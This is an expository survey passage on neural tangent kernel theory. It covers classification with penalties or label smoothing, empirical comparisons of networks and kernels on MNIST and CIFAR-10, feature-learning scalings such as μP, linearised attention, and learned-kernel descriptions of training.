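In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) show that tangent-kernel theory can apply to classification, so Yu and colleagues' conclusion that it does not is too broad. A wide network with a sigmoid at its output does not have a constant kernel, so they treat the sigmoid (or the softmax, for several classes) as part of the loss. They then prove that, under either of two conditions, the network stays within order (log m)ᶜ/√m of its linearisation at all times and for all inputs in a bounded region, where c depends only on the architecture. The proof also requires a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU.

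One condition is a penalty ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖² on the distance from the initial weights. The loss must be convex in the outputs and have a bounded gradient, and cross-entropy satisfies both even with ordinary labels. The proof is the one Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues used for squared error.

If the loss is not convex in the network's output, the penalised objective can have more than one minimum. Plenk and colleagues give the example of squared error applied to the predicted probability, with one training input, a target of ½, a kernel value of 1 and λ = 0.01. When the initial output is 5.5, the penalised objective has minima near 0.98 and 5.24. Gradient flow stops at the second, where the predicted probability is still above 0.99.

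Without a penalty, the condition is that the targets give every class a positive probability. Label smoothing meets this condition, for example by replacing the targets 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. The best output is then finite, here log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. Near it, the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple, 2μ, of the remaining loss, so the loss again decays exponentially towards its minimum. With one output per class, adding the same number to every output does not change the probabilities. The theorem then covers the outputs after subtracting their mean, and therefore the probabilities.

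The two conditions lead to different classifiers. With a penalty and zero initial output, training ends where

f(x) = (1/λ) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)yᵢpᵢ,

so each example's coefficient is its remaining error divided by λ. As λ goes to zero, the norm of f grows and the smallest margin dominates the loss, which turns the solution towards the maximum-margin direction. With label smoothing, every training output must equal its finite target, so the endpoint is the minimum-norm interpolant of ±2.94. That is 2.94 times the function that squared error gives, and it assigns every input to the same class. The two-point example shows the split.

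| Training | Weights | Output at (1, 0), label 1 | Output at (−3, −1), label −1 | Output at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, to the end | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cross-entropy, to t = 1,000 | (6.90, 0.24) | 6.90 | −21.0 | 7.14 |
| Cross-entropy, penalty λ = 0.01 | (3.36, 0.004) | 3.36 | −10.1 | 3.37 |
| Cross-entropy, 5% label smoothing | (2.94, −5.89) | 2.94 | −2.94 | −2.94 |

Reducing the smoothing makes the outputs larger but doesn't change the direction of the weights. A model trained to the end with any amount of smoothing, however small, therefore assigns (1, 1) to a different class than a model trained without it.

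Plenk and colleagues repeated the odd-even MNIST experiment of Yu and colleagues. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With a penalty of λ = 0.01, the kernel stayed almost constant even at a fairly small width. With label smoothing, it converged, but only after moving noticeably from its initial value. Plenk and colleagues expected this, because their theorem requires a larger width as μ shrinks. Their proof gives an extremely small μ, equal to ½ · 2^(−20n) for n examples with two classes, 5% smoothing and zero initial output. In practice, the penalty is therefore more dependable than label smoothing.

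The papers' theorems are consistent and agree on the case they both cover. Yu and colleagues prove that the kernel cannot stay constant if training on ordinary labels continues forever without a penalty. Plenk and colleagues change the objective so that the outputs that minimise it are finite. A sufficiently wide network also stays in the kernel regime if training stops at a fixed time. For networks trained with plain cross-entropy, the practical question is therefore whether the kernel has changed much by the time training ends.

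## How closely real networks follow the kernel limit

Under squared error, a sufficiently wide network of width m provably stays within order 1/√m of its linearisation, but the theorem does not establish whether networks of ordinary width are wide enough. In experiments, the network and its linearisation agree closely when the dataset and the learning rate are small. Convolutional networks have usually classified images more accurately than their kernels, most likely because training changes the features that the kernel limit keeps fixed.

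### Close agreement on small problems

Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of width m on 128 MNIST digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights fell like 1/√m in the first and last layers and like 1/m in the layers between. Both rates are expected if the weights in each layer move a total distance of order one, because a weight matrix between two hidden layers has m² entries and a norm of about m, while the first and last layers have on the order of m entries and norms of order √m. The relative change in the tangent kernel fell roughly like 1/m.

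At width m, the kernel of a random network differs from its infinite-width limit by order 1/√m, while training changes it by only order 1/m. Ignoring constants, these differences are 1% and 0.01% at width 10,000. A network's own initial kernel should therefore predict its training better than the limit kernel does. Lee and colleagues confirmed this for a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 images from two classes of CIFAR-10.

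Their largest test used a Wide ResNet with 1,024 channels in every layer. (A channel is the output of one convolutional filter, and the number of channels plays the role of width.) They trained the network and its linearisation on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using squared error, momentum and mini-batches of eight. Throughout training, the two models had similar accuracy and gave similar outputs on individual images.

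Lee and colleagues used learning rates small enough for training to follow gradient flow closely. They found that the gap between a network and its linearisation grows with the size of the dataset, although a wider network can make up for this. A network trained on a few hundred images therefore matches its linearisation more closely than the same network would on a large dataset.

They nevertheless suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may operate in the kernel regime. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that language model fine-tuning is one such case, since it appears to be nearly linear in the parameters. However, fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode useful features, so the relevant kernel is that of the pretrained network, not the limit kernel of a random one.

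### The accuracy gap on images

Even when a wide network stays close to its kernel limit during training, the best network of the same architecture may predict better than the kernel. Arora and colleagues compared the two in 2019, after finding an efficient way to compute the exact tangent kernel of a convolutional network with infinitely many channels. This kernel compares small patches of one image with small patches of another and combines the results layer by layer. Without pooling, the final step adds up the scores of patches at the same position in both images. Global average pooling averages each channel over all positions, so the kernel compares every position in one image with every position in the other, and an object can match a shifted copy of itself.

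These comparisons take a lot of computation. The time needed to compute the kernel matrix is proportional to the number of layers times the square of the number of images times the square of the number of pixels per image. For two CIFAR-10 images, each layer requires comparing about a million pairs of positions.

To keep the comparison fair, Arora and colleagues trained the finite networks with squared error and without batch normalisation, data augmentation or weight decay. The networks had 1,024 channels, and each result is for the best of three learning rates. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

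| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43% accuracy, then a record for a kernel chosen without looking at the training data, while networks with pooling reached about 83%. Both figures are now out of date. Even in the same year, a ResNet-34 that Hu and colleagues trained with fewer restrictions reached about 94%.

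The kernel was more accurate than the trained networks at shallow depths. Its lead at three layers without pooling is weak evidence, because that network never fitted all its training labels within 3,000 epochs. At four and six layers, the networks fitted their labels and the kernel was still more accurate. Deeper networks overtook the kernel. Going from three layers to 21 raised the accuracy of the networks without pooling by almost 16 points but barely changed the kernel's, so the kernel did not capture everything the networks gained from depth.

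A linearised finite network can perform worse than both the fully trained network and the exact limit kernel. Arora and colleagues built approximate kernels from the gradients of random networks with 128 channels and tested them on telling aeroplanes from cars. These kernels were up to about 5 points less accurate than the exact kernel. A linearised network of practical size thus has fixed features, and its kernel is a noisy version of the limit kernel.

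Jaehoon Lee, Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues made a broader and more controlled comparison in 2020. Kernels outperformed fully connected networks of finite width but not convolutional ones. Large learning rates and weight decay broke the correspondence between networks and kernels. Subtracting the initial output f₀ and averaging several networks made finite networks behave more like infinite ones, as expected, because f₀ leaves a random remainder in the trained network's output. The covariance kernel of untrained networks also frequently outperformed the tangent kernel, so training all the layers does not always help in the infinite-width limit.

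Comparisons between architectures don't show whether fixed features cause the gap. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach tested this more directly by keeping the architecture the same and multiplying the network's output by a large factor, which forces lazy training. Standard convolutional networks were less accurate on images when trained this way. This is good evidence that those networks benefit from training outside the lazy regime, although a large output factor also changes how hard the optimisation is.

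### How depth and large steps offset width

At finite width m, the network's initial output is not exactly Gaussian. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) calculates the leading correction for one hidden layer, which is of order 1/m because the output is a sum of m independent terms. For a ReLU network with standard normal weights, the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 15/m, which is 0.15 for 100 hidden units and too small to matter for 10,000.

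Depth makes the corrections larger. In a ReLU network with the factor √(2/m) at each layer, each hidden layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by

(2/m) Σⱼ σ(zⱼ)²,

where the zⱼ are independent standard normal numbers. This factor has mean 1 and variance 5/m. The factors of different layers are independent, so after D hidden layers the squared length has mean 1 and variance

(1 + 5/m)ᴰ − 1,

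which is about 5D/m as long as D is much smaller than m. The squared length is also the contribution of the output weights to k₀(x, x). With 100 units per layer, its standard deviation is 0.22 after one hidden layer and 0.79 after ten. Reducing the second number to 0.07 takes 10,000 units per layer.

Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica proved in 2019 that the randomness of the whole tangent kernel in ReLU networks also depends on the ratio of depth to width, and that the kernel's average change at the first training step depends on it in the same way. If depth and width grow together, the kernel remains random and still changes during training, even in an infinitely large network. Residual networks have stable infinite-depth limits if each layer's contribution shrinks at a suitable rate as layers are added.

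A large learning rate can quickly change the kernel even in a very wide network. In the toy network of Lewkowycz and colleagues, where the output doubled at every step, the kernel begins to fall after about ½ log₂ m steps. That is 7 steps for 10,000 units and only 20 for a trillion, so training any real network takes long enough for this change to occur. Practitioners often choose learning rates near the largest value at which training remains stable, and the fixed-kernel theorems do not cover learning rates above their threshold.

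### Scalings under which features move at any width

The kernel limit also depends on where the factors of m appear. Give the output of a network with one hidden layer an extra factor m⁻ᵖ:

f(x) = m⁻ᵖ (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼσ(wⱼ·x).

The tangent kernel is then of order m⁻²ᵖ, so the learning rate must be of order m²ᵖ for the predictions to change at a speed of order one. With this learning rate, the input to a hidden unit, wⱼ·x, changes at a speed of order

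m²ᵖ · m^(−p−1/2) = m^(p−1/2).

In the NTK scaling, p is 0 and this speed falls to zero as 1/√m. At p = ½ it stays of order one at any width, so the features move even in the infinite-width limit. The initial output also tends to zero at p = ½.

In the toy network, training changes the squared kernel value s² by an amount proportional to 1/(α²m), where α is the output factor and m is the width. Setting α = 1/√m therefore makes the change the same at every width. With the label 3, the kernel then grows from 2 to about 6.3, whereas in the NTK scaling it grows that much only with a single hidden unit.

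Halverson extends the calculation to deep networks by requiring that the inputs to the hidden units start at order one and that both these inputs and the predictions change at a speed of order one. These conditions determine how every factor, initial variance and learning rate depends on m, up to one free number. Requiring a learning rate that does not depend on the width fixes this number and gives the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced. Practitioners use μP to tune the learning rate on a small model and transfer that rate to a larger one.

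Simon, Kunin and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach that shows both kinds of training in one architecture. A teacher network with three ReLU units labels two-dimensional inputs, and a student with 200 units learns from them. The student's output is α/m times the sum over its units. With α = 0.1, the student's hidden weights grow and cluster around the directions of the teacher's three units. With α = 30, they barely move even though the loss falls. This contrast is consistent with the toy network, where the same scaling makes the change in s² proportional to 1/α², and so 90,000 times as large at α = 0.1 as at α = 30.

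Simon, Kunin and colleagues conclude that the NTK limit is probably not the right infinite-width limit to study, because wide networks in the other limit adapt to structure in the data. That other limit is harder to analyse because its kernel depends on the labels and on the whole course of training. The matrix exponential no longer solves the equations, and there is generally no closed formula for the final predictor.

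### A task that a fixed kernel learns slowly

The advantage of moving features is largest when the labels depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. Let β be an unknown direction of length one, and let the labels be

f°(x) = p₂(β·x) + p₄(β·x),

where p₂ and p₄ are spherical harmonics of frequency 2 and 4 that depend on x only through β·x. Each has mean square one for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions.

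A fully connected network's tangent kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. It therefore has no preferred direction, and by symmetry every harmonic of frequency 4 has the same average learnability. In 100 dimensions there are 4,416,225 such harmonics. The learnabilities of all modes add up to at most n, so on average kernel regression recovers at most the fraction n/4,416,225 of p₄, and the squared error is at least

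(1 − n/4,416,225)².

Reducing the error from p₄ to one quarter takes at least 2.2 million examples. The only property of the kernel that the argument uses is its symmetry, so the bound holds for any depth and activation function.

Alex Damian, Jason Lee and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi proved in 2022 that a two-layer network outside the kernel regime can learn polynomials of this kind from order d² examples, up to logarithmic factors. In 100 dimensions d² is 10,000, although the theorem's constants could make the required number considerably larger. They assume Gaussian inputs, which lie close to a sphere in high dimensions.

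The first gradient step explains the rate. The update to a hidden unit's weights w is on average proportional to (β·w)β, because the frequency-2 part of the labels makes the gradient point along β. If w has length one and a random direction, β·w is about 1/√d in size. With n examples, the random error in the update has length about √(d/n), so the average update exceeds the error once n is larger than d². After a large enough step, all the hidden units respond mainly to β·x, and the output weights only have to fit a function of one variable.

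The proof uses a simplified procedure that takes one large step on the hidden weights and then trains the output weights separately. It also needs the labels to contain a quadratic part, because the first step would give a much weaker signal with p₄ alone. The network's advantage comes from the hidden direction. A general polynomial of degree four in 100 variables has over four million coefficients, and a network whose features move would still need enough data to determine them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues give this kind of structure as the reason nonlinear networks provably need fewer examples than kernels, and they say the sample sizes predicted from linearised networks are often too pessimistic.

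### Attention and the kernel regime

Most of these results concern fully connected or convolutional networks. Current language models are transformers, whose central operation, attention, updates each element of a sequence with a weighted average of the others. The weights depend on how well the elements match. Earlier work derived Gaussian and tangent-kernel limits for attention layers as the number of parallel attention heads goes to infinity. With a single head, the infinite-width limit of the output is not Gaussian.

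*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) studies a simplified form of attention that omits the exponential usually applied to the matching scores. If the rows of X are the training inputs, this attention replaces X with XXᵀX, so each input becomes a sum of all the training inputs, weighted by its inner products with them. A ReLU network with one hidden layer then learns from the transformed inputs.

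The transformation raises the singular values of X to the third power. The inner products between the inputs form the matrix G = XXᵀ, and the transformation turns it into G³. The ratio of its largest to its smallest positive eigenvalue, κ, becomes κ³. From a bound on the random error of the initial kernel, Minoza and colleagues derive a required width of order

κ⁶ n log n.

Measurements of κ ≈ 1,200 for MNIST and 8,700 for CIFAR-10 give widths above 10²⁴ and 10²⁹. The study that made these measurements also trained networks of up to 4,096 units and measured the distance between the networks' predictions and those of the infinite-width kernel.

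| | 16 units | 1,024 units | 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, without attention | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST, with attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, without attention | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

The distance falls as networks without attention get wider, but it rises between these widths in networks with attention. The networks with attention therefore show no sign of approaching their kernel limit.

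The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The derivation shows that a width of 10²⁴ is enough to control the random error, but not that a narrower network must have a large error. The attention step has no trainable weights, and the trained part is an ordinary ReLU network, whose kernel must converge at sufficient width. The experiments rescale each transformed input to length one, after which κ is no longer exactly cubed. On CIFAR-10, the networks with attention were closer to their kernel predictions than those without it at every width in the table. Minoza and colleagues trained with Adam and a weight penalty, either of which can move the endpoint of training away from the ridgeless estimator for reasons unrelated to attention.

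Distance from the kernel regime matters in practice because several methods for estimating how much a training example influenced a prediction assume that the network is close to it. Minoza and colleagues made small adversarial changes to the most influential tenth of the training images and recomputed each image's influence. On MNIST with all ten classes, the influence changed sign for 28.9% of these images with attention and 3.3% without it. The difference disappeared on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, so it depends on the data as well as the architecture. With the exponential restored, the distance to the kernel limit was nearly zero, but only because the transformed inputs had become almost identical.

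### A solvable baseline and a kernel that training learns

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (April 2026) treat the linearised network as a solvable model, comparable to the harmonic oscillator in physics. The model links a network's architecture to a preference for certain functions, predicts average test error, and reproduces phenomena such as double descent, in which test error peaks near the point where a model has just enough capacity to fit its training data, then falls again. They state explicitly that the model lacks the feature learning and non-convex optimisation of real networks.

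In July 2026 Halverson put the objection more sharply. When the kernel is frozen, training does not change how errors on the training examples affect the network's predictions elsewhere, and the hidden representations stay near their random start. Halverson concludes in the lectures, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning," but still calls the frozen kernel a beautiful and tractable toy. The two accounts agree on what the limit leaves out and differ mainly in emphasis. The experiments with convolutional networks and the single-direction task support the objection, while the accurate learning curves for fully connected networks show that the baseline is useful within its range.

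A third view keeps kernel regression but lets training choose the kernel. Dou and Liang (2019), in *Training Neural Networks as Learning Data-adaptive Kernels*, proved a version for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a vanishing weight penalty. Write the network as f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼσ(wⱼ·x) and add half of λ times the squared length of all the weights to the loss. Wherever training comes to rest, the derivative with respect to each output weight is zero:

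Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)σ(wⱼ·xᵢ) + λvⱼ = 0.

Solving for vⱼ and substituting the result into the network gives

f(x) = h(x, X)(H + λI)⁻¹y, with h(x, x′) = Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)σ(wⱼ·x′),

where H = h(X, X) and the wⱼ are the hidden weights at the end of training. If this kernel has a limit as λ goes to zero, the network becomes ridgeless regression with the learned kernel, h(x, X)H⁺y.

Learning the kernel can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose the labels are β·x and training has aligned a single linear hidden unit with β. The learned kernel is then a multiple of (β·x)(β·x′), and ridgeless regression recovers the true function from one noiseless example with β·x ≠ 0. With the fixed kernel x·x′, it generally needs d examples, where d is the dimension of x.

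The kernel h describes only the hidden features, while the tangent kernel also contains the gradients of the hidden weights. Dou and Liang use this difference to characterise the error that remains when training stops before reaching an interpolant. The error lies in the set of functions that the final tangent kernel cannot change, which can be much smaller than the set that h cannot represent. For example, with a single hidden unit, the matrix H has rank at most one, while the tangent kernel matrix can have rank d.

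The result holds at any width and does not assume lazy training. Any network with a linear output layer satisfies the same equation when its training objective penalises the output weights. But the result is less informative than the kernel limit. The formula cannot predict the endpoint of training, because finding h requires training the network. Since h depends on the labels, the prediction is no longer linear in them, and the theorems on noise and learning curves for fixed kernels do not carry over directly.

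The exact training equation leads to another description with a changing kernel. Integrating it over time gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ kₜ(x, xᵢ)(fₜ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) dt.

Pedro Domingos used this formula in 2020 to argue that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to mini-batches, momentum and Adam. The extension holds for the average output, with an error proportional to the learning rate, and its assumptions exclude the ReLU. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has the same coefficient for every input x. In this formula, the errors multiply a kernel that changes during training, so the effective coefficient generally depends on x as well. The formula shows which training examples contributed to a prediction, but it does not restrict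 which functions a network can learn.

A learned kernel can still be useful in a bound on the test error. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, measure complexity with the gradients of the trained network instead of those at initialisation. When the curvature of the network contributes little, their effective dimension is

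Σⱼ (μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))²,

where the μⱼ are the eigenvalues of the average outer product of the trained gradients and λ is the strength of the weight penalty for an averaged loss. The gap between test and training error is at most of the order of the square root of this dimension divided by n. If training leaves ten eigenvalues far above λ and the rest far below, the effective dimension is about ten, however many parameters the network has. In their experiments on artificial data and standard regression datasets, training compressed the gradient features in this way, and the bound agreed with the measured gaps. The theorem concerns new noisy labels at the same training inputs, so it does not bound the error at new inputs.
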